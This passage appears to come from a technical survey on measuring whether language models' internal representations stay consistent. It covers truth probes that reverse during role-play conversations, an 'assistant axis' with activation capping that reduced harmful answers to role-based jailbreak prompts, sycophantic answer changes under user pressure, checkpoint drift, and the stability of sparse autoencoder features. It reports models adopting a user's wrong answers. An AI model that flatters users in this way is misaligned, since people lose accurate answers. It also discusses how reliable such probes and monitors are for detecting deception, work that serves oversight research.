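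Directions that control behaviour can also depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer and pushed the states along it. With no context, this made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No". For the consciousness questions, the effect was much the same before and after. The experiment shows that an intervention tested in short prompts can have the opposite effect later in a conversation. It doesn't show that the factuality direction controls behaviour, because the direction they pushed along was fitted at a different token.

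The probe may also never have tracked the concept, as was evidently the case on opposite day. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in a model's early layers, most of what separates true statements from false ones is a direction that works for affirmative sentences and gives reversed results for negated ones. At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both. A probe fitted mostly on affirmative sentences at such a layer could therefore appear to reverse just because a conversation used more negations.

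In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answers in a conversation were correct, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when a wrong answer became correct, as it should, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. The probe seemed to track whether the model was sticking with its answer more than whether the answer was true. The pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold for four other models.

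Ruling out such substitutes requires testing the probe on inputs where they differ from the concept: negated sentences, repeated errors, and prompts that ask for wrong answers. The more robust probe in the Gemma experiments was trained on only one kind of reversal, so it may still have tracked whichever answer suited the context. One could train a probe on questions from several role-play conversations, again with the true answers as labels, and test it on a new conversation. If it worked there, the model would still encode the true answer somewhere, even while giving the role-play answer.

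### The role-play reading

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that Gemma's states adapt to a role the conversation suggests, rather than that the model has changed its mind in any deeper sense. Several of their results fit this well. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margins swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Replayed conversations had much the same effect as live ones, in which the model produced the words itself. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, changed the margins far less than the conversations did.

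They also partly undid the reversal by adding one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margins on the chakra questions moved back a long way, but not above zero.

This interpretation has limits, some of which Lampinen and colleagues point out. They read the states after the answer was in place, so they can't tell whether these states play any part in choosing it. Asking the question may also change the role, and they haven't found the mechanism. Saying that the model is playing a role also explains only when the reversal happens, not what the probe is measuring when it does. A role could change the represented judgement, move the concept or expose a bad probe.

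Later evidence suggests that playing a role isn't enough to reverse a truth probe's output. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical characters from past eras. They then used a probe to score false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Given only a system prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test. The probe scored these statements somewhat higher than other falsehoods on the same subjects, but still on the false side.

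Sturgeon and colleagues also tested commitment by having the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers maintained these falsehoods only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements the character would have accepted. They often backed down while staying in character. This test is also useful for reversed margins, because a model that is only playing along should back down easily.

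Several differences could explain why Gemma's margins reversed when Llama's barely moved. The models, probes and questions were all different. The Gemma conversations were also about the same claims that the questions tested, and often about the model itself, whereas a prompt to play Darwin doesn't mention the aether. Where the probe reads the states is a less likely reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message but report similar results for statements in the model's own. Running both probes on the same conversations would probably do more to explain the difference than further argument about role-play.

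### Drift along the assistant axis

If conversations do change the role, we should be able to measure the role directly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Assistant Axis* for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged its states over the responses to get one vector per role. They then subtracted the average of these role vectors from the vector for the model's normal behaviour, which gave a direction from playing some other character to being the usual assistant.

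Other language models played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, of up to 15 turns each. The states stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The content of the latest user message predicted where the next response would fall on the axis, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position. That may be right, but the two influences are hard to separate in these conversations, because an emotional message usually follows other emotional messages. The replica test could separate them by sending the same message after a conversation about coding and after one that resembles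 therapy, then measuring the distance between the two responses along the axis.

Unlike a truth margin, a position on this axis has no correct value. What makes it useful is its link to behaviour. When a first message put the model in a role and a second made a harmful request, the position after the first had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second. Lu and colleagues also stopped the states from moving too far from the assistant end:

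*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the unit vector along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. With τ = 5, a state at 3 moves to 5 and a state at 8 stays where it is. Applying this in several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get around safety training, without lowering scores on capability tests.

The axis comes from short exchanges, and the Gemma experiments are a reason to check whether it still represents the same thing late in a conversation. One could do this by recomputing the axis from role prompts given late in a conversation and comparing it with the original, as with a refitted probe.

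### Gradual evidence and sudden reversals

A margin can also show a change before the answers do. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the context as evidence about which of two concepts applies, for example whether the model should answer as a psychopath or as its usual self. The log odds of the unusual concept after *N* examples of it are

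log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

where *b* is the starting point, *m* is how strongly someone steers the states towards the concept, *a* is the effect of that steering, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less.

With *b* = −8, γ = 2, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log odds of an answer that fits the persona are −4 after 4 examples, −2 after 9, 0 after 16, 2 after 25 and 4 after 36. The corresponding probabilities are about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. If a model always gives its most likely answer, its answers appear unchanged until the sixteenth example, even though the log odds have risen halfway from −8 to 0 after four. Steering with *a*·*m* = 2 reduces the number of examples needed to reach even odds from 16 to 9.

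Bigelow and colleagues fitted this equation to the yes/no answers of Llama-3.1-8B in five sets of persona questions. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and the predicted crossing points were almost as accurate.

A fall in the average margin from 4 to 1 may therefore be a warning even if accuracy is unchanged. The Gemma experiments provide slight evidence of this. Margins on generic questions fell after the exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies, although accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%. But the equation describes averages of outputs, and a probe's score is at best an estimate of the log odds behind them. The equation also applies only to examples that all point the same way. In the argument between two models, the margins swung with every message, so the number of messages wouldn't predict them.

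The equation also does not clearly distinguish role-play from belief. Under the equation, adopting a role counts as an update about which role the context calls for. A model could make that update sensibly and still give false answers about chakras.

### Updating or inconsistency

A change in a margin is legitimate if the conversation supplied a reason for it. Bayes' rule says how large the change should be:

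log odds afterwards = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the new text would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model gives 99% to the claim that sound can't travel through a vacuum, which is log odds of 4.6. A user then insists that it can. If people insist on this three times as often when it is true as when it is false, the log odds should fall by ln 3 ≈ 1.1, to 3.5, which is still 97%. If the same user repeats the claim, the log odds should barely change. The model would be at fault if it came to favor the user's claim, but not if its log odds fell slightly.

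Some texts change the question instead of supplying evidence about its answer. On opposite day, "Yes" is the requested answer to a question whose true answer is "No", and in a story the question may be about an invented world. Only a probe for the requested answer, not one for real-world truth, should reverse in these cases, so the definition of a metric has to specify which kind of probe it is for. People disagree about some of the answers to the consciousness questions, so a negative margin there means disagreement with the experimenters' labels, which isn't always an error.

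The chakra conversation is a clearer case because it contains assertions but hardly any evidence, and a model's earlier statements shouldn't count as evidence for themselves. If the probe tracks truth, the reversal is a fault. If it tracks what the character in the conversation would say, the states have adapted correctly, and the mistake is using the probe as a lie detector.

Tran shows how to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure. The experiment distinguished what the user's reply does (asks again, agrees or objects) from whether it supplies an answer. Among 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once, asking again several times fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing. A plausible wrong answer from the user also overturned many correct ones, so the model was mostly following whichever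 answer the user supplied rather than updating well.

The test therefore has to include both correct and incorrect suggestions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sorts changed answers by whether they move towards the truth and whether the model visibly reworks the problem. When a user sounded certain, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's changed answers that included visible reworking fell to 43%. Correct opinions still moved its answers 45.5 percentage points more than incorrect ones did.

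The same comparison works for margins. If a sound argument raises the average margin by 3 and an equally confident bad one lowers it by 1, the states respond at least partly to the quality of the argument. If both raise it by 3, the states respond only to the presence of an argument. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) notes that changed answers alone don't identify a factual representation inside the model, so the comparison has to use the states themselves.

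Two more checks need no judgement about how strong the evidence is. Reversing the order of two independent pieces of evidence should not change the final margin. If a user makes a claim and then withdraws it as a typing error, the margin should return to its earlier value, apart from the small change that a neutral exchange of the same length would cause.

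## Measuring consistency across training steps and training runs

Further training changes a network's weights, so the same question in the same context can later produce a different internal state. A probe that worked before the change may then fail without warning. Comparing two networks trained from different seeds is even harder, because they never shared any weights.

### Comparing two versions of one model

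During training, developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. The same procedure works for two checkpoints and for a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data.

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs that the new training data doesn't contain. Some should concern the subject of the new training and some should be unrelated to it, with separate scores for each.
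2. Give both versions exactly the same tokens. Fine-tuned models often come with a new chat format, and the extra tokens would change the states by themselves. For yes/no questions, fill in the answers, because the two versions may answer differently.
3. Record the same layer and token position in both versions, and subtract one common mean from both sets of states.
4. Compute the similarity, and compare it with the similarity for shuffled inputs.
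5. Repeat the comparison with a control version that has had equally long training on ordinary text.

Suppose the cosine similarity between a model's original and current representations of general questions falls from 1 to 0.90 after fine-tuning on medical notes, and to 0.93 after equally long training on ordinary text. The medical content then accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.10 drop.

The raw cosine is a good first measure because both versions start with the same axes, and CKA shows whether the inputs have kept their arrangement even if the axes have moved. Neither reveals much about a single property, so anyone who relies on a truth probe should also carry it over unchanged and compute its margins on the new states. If the old probe fails, a second probe fitted on the new states helps to explain why:

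| Old probe | Refitted probe | CKA | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | High | Little has changed |
| Fails | Works | High | The states have rotated together |
| Fails | Works | Low | The arrangement has changed, but the information is still there |
| Works | Works | Low | The change lies mostly in directions the probe doesn't read |
| Fails | Fails | High | The property lay in a low-variance direction and is gone, or is no longer linear |

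Margins also depend on the length of the states. If fine-tuning makes every state 20% longer, every margin from an unchanged probe grows by 20%, although the probe ranks the answers as before. The share of questions with a positive margin stays the same.

In a long series of checkpoints, each one needs to be compared with the first as well as with its predecessor, because comparing only consecutive checkpoints can hide a slow drift. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so eleven such steps in the same direction add up to almost 90 degrees, or a cosine near 0.

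*Representation Stability in a Minimal Continual Learning Agent* (Subramanian, 2026) tracks the cosine similarity between an agent's successive states. The agent, which is not a neural network, stores its state as a list of word counts that grows as it reads. It read only 497 tokens in eight runs. The similarity reached 0.9868 on the fourth run, fell to 0.8957 when the agent read a long document on another subject, and rose to 0.9984 by the eighth run.

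Most of the rise is probably due to arithmetic rather than recovery, as Subramanian describes it. If a new text shares no words with the old ones and adds a vector half as long as the accumulated state, the cosine between the old and new states is 1/√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89. If the new vector is only a tenth as long, the cosine is 0.995. The fifth run added 240 tokens to 153, and the eighth added 33 to 464. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training can create a similar illusion in neural networks, since smaller steps bring successive checkpoints closer together. A real recovery would bring the state back towards its position before the disturbance.

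### Fine-tuning and forgetting

*RL's Razor* compares how much a model forgets under two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The experimenters trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting by the drop in its scores on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused hardly any forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning caused a lot, especially in maths.

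They also compared the states for random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning, using CKNNA, the variant of CKA that includes only near neighbours. For models with similar accuracy on the new task, CKNNA was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Unrelated paragraphs were a sensible choice because changes in their states are hard to justify as part of learning the new task.

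The gap is large, but both numbers are hard to interpret without a chance level. The inner products of close neighbours are mostly positive, and the cosine between two lists of positive numbers can be high even if the lists are unrelated. For example, if every entry is randomly 4 or 6, the cosine is about 0.96. The chance level is therefore above zero and depends on how much the inner products vary.

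It would be natural to conclude that the more a model's states change, the more it forgets. A smaller experiment in the same paper counts against this. A small network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and the experimenters measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. They then tested how well various quantities predicted the forgetting, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect prediction:

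| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| Change in outputs on the new task (KL divergence from the original network) | 0.96 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal states, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

The same amount of change in the states went with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method. The change in outputs also predicted forgetting well in the language models, though less strongly (R² of 0.71).

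These results are compatible with the CKNNA scores because the small experiment used the plain distance between old and new states, which counts a rotation as change, while CKNNA ignores rotations. The scores of 0.94 and 0.56 also come from only one comparison of two methods, so they can't show how well CKNNA would predict forgetting across many models. For now, a drop in similarity is a good reason to rerun the old benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the model has lost anything.

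Training a model with reinforcement learning also does not guarantee that its states are stable. The small network's digit task had many correct labelings. When the experimenters used the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

Comparing weights is a poor substitute for comparing states. According to *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning appeared to change only a few weights in earlier work because small updates were rounded away in a 16-bit number format. The same training in a 32-bit format performed equally well and changed weights throughout the network.

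### Choosing a checkpoint by its activations

A model that performs best on its training task may not be the best starting point for another task. In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) choose a checkpoint by comparing how the activations for two kinds of input change during training. The source inputs resemble the training data, and the target inputs come from the task the model will later perform. If both sets of activations change in the same direction, further training probably helps with both kinds of input. The method selects the checkpoint where they start to move in opposite directions.

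For each layer, the method computes four statistics of the activations, including their mean and their mean square. It then follows each statistic over the τ + 1 checkpoints, numbered 0 to τ, once for the source inputs and once for the target inputs. The score for stopping at checkpoint *i* is

score(*i*) = (*i*/τ) · corr(0, *i*) − ((τ − *i*)/τ) · corr(*i*, τ)

where corr(*a*, *b*) is the correlation between the source and target curves from checkpoint *a* to checkpoint *b*. Suppose τ = 10, and the correlation is 0.9 up to checkpoint 6 and −0.8 afterwards. The score for checkpoint 6 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. If the correlation is 0.5 up to checkpoint 8 and −0.9 afterwards, the score for checkpoint 8 is only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Small networks use the layer and statistic with the highest score. In deep networks, each layer proposes a stopping point, and layers that show a stronger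 divergence get more weight in the average.

Guiroy and colleagues tested this on ConvNeXt-Large, an image network with about 200 million parameters, using only five unlabelled target images at a time. The usual method picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out source images. On food recognition, that checkpoint gave 41.7% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the one their method chose and 44.5% for the best available. For plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection, the figures were 19.5%, 21.1% and 21.4%. On four other datasets, no earlier checkpoint was better than the usual choice, and their method lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

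This is useful for choosing checkpoints, but "coherence" here means something different from agreement between the states of one input. Like other summary statistics, the four used here ignore which input produced which state, so a model could score well even if the state for every question had moved a long way. The tests covered only image networks, and the checkpoint method assumes that performance on the target peaks no later than performance on the source.

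Guiroy and colleagues report that the direction of change predicted performance on the target much better than the distance between the source and target statistics did. Together with *RL's Razor*, this suggests that the size of a change in activations is a poor guide to whether the change is harmful.

### What one run can reproduce of another

For networks trained from different seeds, an alternative to CKA is to train a third network to predict one network's states from the other's and see how much it gets wrong. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, did this for image networks trained to recognise bird species. They split the states *x* of one network into parts:

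*x* = *x*⁽⁰⁾ + *x*⁽¹⁾ + *x*⁽²⁾ + *x*ᐞ

A linear map from the other network's states predicts *x*⁽⁰⁾. Predicting *x*⁽¹⁾ takes one nonlinear step and predicting *x*⁽²⁾ takes two. A penalty on the nonlinear parts makes the simpler ones do as much of the work as possible. The remainder, *x*ᐞ, is what the other network can't reproduce, and its share of the variance, Var(*x*ᐞ)/Var(*x*), measures how unstable the training is. The scores were:

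| | AlexNet, layer 4 | AlexNet, layer 5 | VGG-16, earlier layer | VGG-16, later layer | ResNet-34, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.124 | 0.196 | 0.776 |
| Different halves of the training images | 0.089 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 0.198 | 0.275 |

Most of what AlexNet and VGG-16 shared across seeds was linear. In layer 4 of AlexNet, the linear part made up about 82% of the variance and the two nonlinear parts about 10%.

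Liang and colleagues suggest that ResNet-34 differs so much between seeds because a deeper network overfits when training images are scarce. This explanation doesn't fit the second row well. Each of those networks was trained on half as many images, so they should have overfitted more, yet the unshared part fell from 0.776 to 0.275.

They also found that the shared part was often more useful than the rest. When they replaced one network's states with the part that a second network of the same type could reproduce, and then retrained the layers above, accuracy rose by about 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points. So part of what differs between runs is probably noise, at least in small networks trained on few images.

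Unlike CKA, this measure can give different results depending on which network's states are used to reproduce the other's. If network A recognises 320 species and network B only distinguishes birds from dogs, A's states may reproduce B's well while B's reproduce A's poorly. When a large model is compared with a compressed copy, the informative direction is from the copy to the original, because it shows what the compression discarded.

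The map should be scored on different inputs from those used to fit it because, as with CCA, a linear map can fit almost anything when there are fewer inputs than neurons. The measure is also unaffected by rotations, stretches and even some nonlinear changes, so two runs can share nearly all their variance even if they have no direction in common that a person could label.

### Why features need to reappear

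A sparse autoencoder could make a coherence metric much easier to interpret by providing labelled directions. A researcher could then report that a feature for "statement contradicts known facts" stopped responding, rather than that the cosine fell to 0.90. But the autoencoder is also a trained network with its own seed. If a researcher trains a new one for each checkpoint and 40% of the features have no counterpart at the next checkpoint, the mismatch could come from either the model or the autoencoder.

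This problem is separate from that of features whose meaning shifts within a conversation. A feature could keep its meaning throughout every conversation and still be missing from another autoencoder trained on the same states.

Measuring how many features reappear starts with a table of similarities. Each feature has a direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Entry *S*ᵢⱼ is the cosine between feature *i* of one autoencoder and feature *j* of another. The mean maximum cosine takes the best match for each feature and averages:

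mean maximum cosine = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ

One-to-one matching allows each feature of the second autoencoder to serve as a match only once, and finds the pairing σ with the highest total:

one-to-one score = (1/*n*) max over σ of Σᵢ *S*ᵢ,σ(ᵢ)

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Suppose each autoencoder has two features, with these similarities:

| | Feature 1 of run B | Feature 2 of run B |
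|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 of run A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Feature 2 of run A | 0.85 | 0.3 |

Both features of run A are closest to the first feature of run B, so the mean maximum cosine is (0.9 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875. One-to-one matching uses the higher-scoring of the two possible pairings. Pairing first with first and second with second gives (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, and the other pairing gives (0.8 + 0.85)/2 = 0.825, so the score is 0.825. The mean maximum cosine also depends on which run's features are averaged over. Averaging over run B's features gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

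One-to-one matching is better for estimating how much of a dictionary two runs share, because it doesn't let one feature count as the match for several others. Looking up the best match is reasonable for checking whether a particular feature has a counterpart. Chance alone produces scores above zero with either method. For example, among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.17.

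Reappearance probability applies to a single feature. It is the share of *M* other training runs that contain a match above some threshold θ, often 0.7:

*r*ᵢ = (number of runs in which maxⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ ≥ θ) / *M*

Some papers instead call a feature stable only if it reappears in all the other runs, which makes the result depend on the number of runs. If a feature has a 70% chance of reappearing in any given run, it has a 49% chance of counting as stable with two other runs and a 4% chance with nine. A reported share of stable features is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

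### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds may share as few as 30% of their features, as Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. That figure came from an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. If it is typical, a feature has about a 70% chance of going missing after retraining even when the model hasn't changed, so a missing feature is hardly evidence that the model has changed.

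Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much higher consistency is possible and that researchers should report it routinely. They trained seven kinds of autoencoder, each with 16,384 features, on states from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured agreement between seeds by matching features one to one. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* most active features for each token, scored about 0.80.

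That score is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each kind of autoencoder its highest consistency. It is also an average cosine, whereas the 30% is a share of features, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The two papers do disagree about TopK autoencoders, which Song and colleagues found among the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found them more dependent on the seed than an older design with the same number of active features. This may be partly because Song and colleagues chose settings for consistency, while Paulo and Belrose matched the number of active features.

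Song and colleagues also took absolute values of the cosines, so a feature and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. This is harmless if activations can be negative, but misleading otherwise, because a feature for truth would match a feature for falsehood.

Matched features with higher cosine similarity also tended to have more similar meanings. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another rated the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 4.12 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58. About 83% of the pairs were above 0.58.

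The average hides how strongly consistency depends on how often a feature fires. The 127 rarest features, active on at most about two tokens per million, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most common. The low consistency of rare features is a problem for safety work, because a feature for something unusual, such as deliberate deception, may well be one of them. A tracker should report the consistency of the features it follows instead of relying on the dictionary's average.

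Song and colleagues support their optimism with a theorem on sparse codes. If every state is an exact sum of at most *k* features, and no two different sums of *k* features coincide, then with suitable data the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its features. Real autoencoders meet these conditions only loosely, since they never reconstruct states exactly. The theorem's bound on the number of suitable inputs is also high, at about 940,000 for a toy dictionary with 16 features, three of them active at a time. The corresponding experiment used only 50,000, yet TopK autoencoders recovered the true features almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle, but doesn't guarantee it for a language model.

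Their synthetic data also show that features can be correct even when they are inconsistent across seeds. When an autoencoder had 160 features for data made from 80, its agreement was 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 with autoencoders trained from other seeds. With more features than it needed, each run could represent the same true feature in several nearly equivalent ways.

### Stable subspaces and crowded features

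Lim and colleagues build on Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who estimated reappearance probabilities from many autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that individual features can be unstable while the subspaces that contain them are reproducible. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns the same plane with both directions rotated by 45 degrees. No feature then has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature from the other run. With a threshold of 0.9, both features would count as lost. With a threshold of 0.7, both would count as found, although neither has a true counterpart.

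Someone tracking features could therefore follow a group of related features together, measuring how much of each direction's squared length lies within the space spanned by the other run's group. In the rotated example, that share is 100%. However, a subspace is harder to name than a feature, and a large enough subspace would contain almost any direction, so the result needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

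Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features would reappear without training more autoencoders. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, whose states have 512 dimensions, from three seeds for each value of *k*. A feature counted as stable if it had a match above 0.7 in both other runs:

| Features active per token (*k*) | Stable features | Features that fired regularly | AUROC for predicting stability |
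|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% | 0.868 |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% | 0.863 |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% | 0.708 |

Only about 16% of the features that fired regularly at *k* = 256 were stable, so inactive features don't explain the collapse there. A possible reason is the theorem's uniqueness condition, which requires any 2*k* features to be linearly independent. This is impossible if 2*k* exceeds the number of dimensions, so with 512 dimensions, *k* = 256 is the largest value at which the condition could hold. Paulo and Belrose also found that a higher *k* makes features less stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

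The predictor used six statistics from a single run, such as how often a feature fires and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. Its AUROC at *k* = 64, averaged over the three seeds, was 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which had an AUROC of 0.816. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where each feature goes.

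A crowded feature might simply have more chances of finding something similar in the other run. Lim and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than chance. Second, they checked whether matched features fired together. The median correlation between the activations of a feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This is good evidence that most matches are real, and counts against the worry that features pass the threshold merely because they lie in a shared subspace.

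The predictor did almost as well on larger Pythia models as predictors fitted directly to those models. It scored 0.772 on GPT-2 small, a model from another family, but only after the statistics were rescaled for it. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

Several choices probably make the results look better than they would in ordinary use. All runs processed the training text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say likely makes features easier to match. The predictor was also fitted and tested only on clear cases, leaving out features that reappeared in just one of the other two runs. And all the models are small. Still, the predicted chance that a feature will reappear is useful for deciding which features to track before spending weeks interpreting them.

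### Following a feature over time

The safest way to track features across checkpoints is usually to train one autoencoder and apply it unchanged to all of them. This prevents differences in the autoencoder's seed from affecting the comparison, just as reusing a probe avoids the effect of refitting. The researcher then has to monitor the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder misses 10% of the variance at the first checkpoint and 25% at the last, the model has developed structure that the old features don't describe, and a stable feature score doesn't measure that structure.

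A feature's activation in a fixed TopK autoencoder can also drop to zero without any change in the feature's direction. Suppose *k* = 64 and a feature is the 60th most active on some question. If ten lower-ranked features overtake it after fine-tuning, it falls to 70th place and its activation becomes zero, even if its score before the TopK cut is the same. Recording the scores before the cut distinguishes this from a real loss of the feature.

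When the model has changed so much that it needs a new autoencoder, comparing the old and new autoencoders requires a baseline from two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds. If the baseline one-to-one score is 0.80 and the score between autoencoders for two different checkpoints is 0.76, only the gap of 0.04 is evidence that the model changed.

Comparing the tokens on which two features fire provides a second check that doesn't depend on their directions. If a feature from the new autoencoder has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a feature from the old one and fires on the same tokens, it is reasonable to treat them as the same feature. If it fires on different tokens, it shouldn't keep the old feature's label, however similar their directions are.

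## Measuring whether represented beliefs fit together

The measurements so far check whether a state, a direction or a feature has stayed the same. Beliefs about related claims should instead differ in ways that fit the laws of probability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that a researcher can test this without knowing which beliefs are true. Its example is the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether that number is even or odd, but a model that gives 70% to "even" should give 30% to "odd".

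### From scores to credences

A probe's score φ = *w*·*h* + *b* can be any number. The logistic function turns it into a credence between 0 and 1:

credence = 1/(1 + e^(−φ))

A probe score of 0 becomes a credence of 50%, 0.85 becomes 70% and −0.85 becomes 30%. To test a claim against its negation, the researcher runs the model on each sentence separately and applies the same probe to both resulting states. The two credences add up to 100% exactly when the two scores add up to zero.

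The credences depend on the length of the weight vector *w* as well as its direction. Suppose a claim scores 2 and its negation −1.5, which gives credences of 88% and 18%, or 106% in total. Multiplying *w* and *b* by ten keeps each credence on its original side of 50% but moves them to almost exactly 100% and 0%, so the discrepancy disappears. Logistic regression tends to produce long weight vectors when it can separate the training examples perfectly, which is common with few examples and thousands of dimensions. It is therefore worth rescaling the scores on held-out questions until about 70% of the claims with a credence of 70% are true. Rescaling needs labelled answers, which the coherence test doesn't.

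### The nearest coherent credences

A set of credences is coherent if some probability distribution over possible worlds produces all of them, where a possible world is one consistent way of making each claim true or false. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence by the smallest loss between the credences *q* and any coherent set *p*:

incoherence(*q*) = min over coherent *p* of Σᵢ ℓ(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

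The function ℓ measures how far apart two credences are. It is zero only when they are equal and strictly convex in *p*, which makes the nearest coherent set unique. A simple choice is ℓ = 2(*p* − *q*)².

Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. Coherent credences have the form *p* and 1 − *p*, and the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6, so the nearest such pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The incoherence is 2 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.04. For a claim and its negation, the incoherence always equals the square of the difference between the sum of the probe's credences and 1, here (0.7 + 0.5 − 1)².

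Now suppose the credences are P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.5, P(A and B) = 0.3 and P(A or B) = 0.6. No two of these conflict, but together they break the law

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

because the left side is 1.1 and the right side is 0.9. The cheapest repair lowers the two credences on the left by 0.05 each and raises the two on the right by 0.05 each. The nearest coherent credences are 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.65, and the incoherence is 4 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.02.

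Both examples violate a probability law by 0.2, but the second has half the incoherence because the correction is spread over four credences instead of two. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets with the same logical structure. They are also easier to compute for small sets. Scoring a large set requires a search over the probabilities of all the worlds, and 20 logically independent claims already have about a million worlds.

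The score can be interpreted directly in terms of accuracy. Hess and Levine recount a theorem by Predd and colleagues that the nearest coherent credences have a lower loss than the incoherent ones whatever the truth is, provided the loss comes from a suitable scoring rule. One such loss is the penalty 2(truth − credence)², where truth is 1 for true and 0 for false. If the claim in the first example is true, the penalty is 0.68 for the original credences and 0.64 for the repaired ones. If it is false, the penalties are 1.48 and 1.44. The repair lowers the penalty by 0.04 either way, which is exactly the incoherence score.

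Squared loss gives a gap of a given size the same score wherever it occurs. Credences of 0.99 and 0.06 for a claim and its negation have an incoherence of 0.0025, and so do 0.55 and 0.50. With KL divergence, another of Hess and Levine's options for the loss, the first pair scores about 0.022 and the second still about 0.0025. KL divergence is the better choice for a monitor that acts only on very high credences, because the difference between 99% and the 94% implied by the negation matters there.

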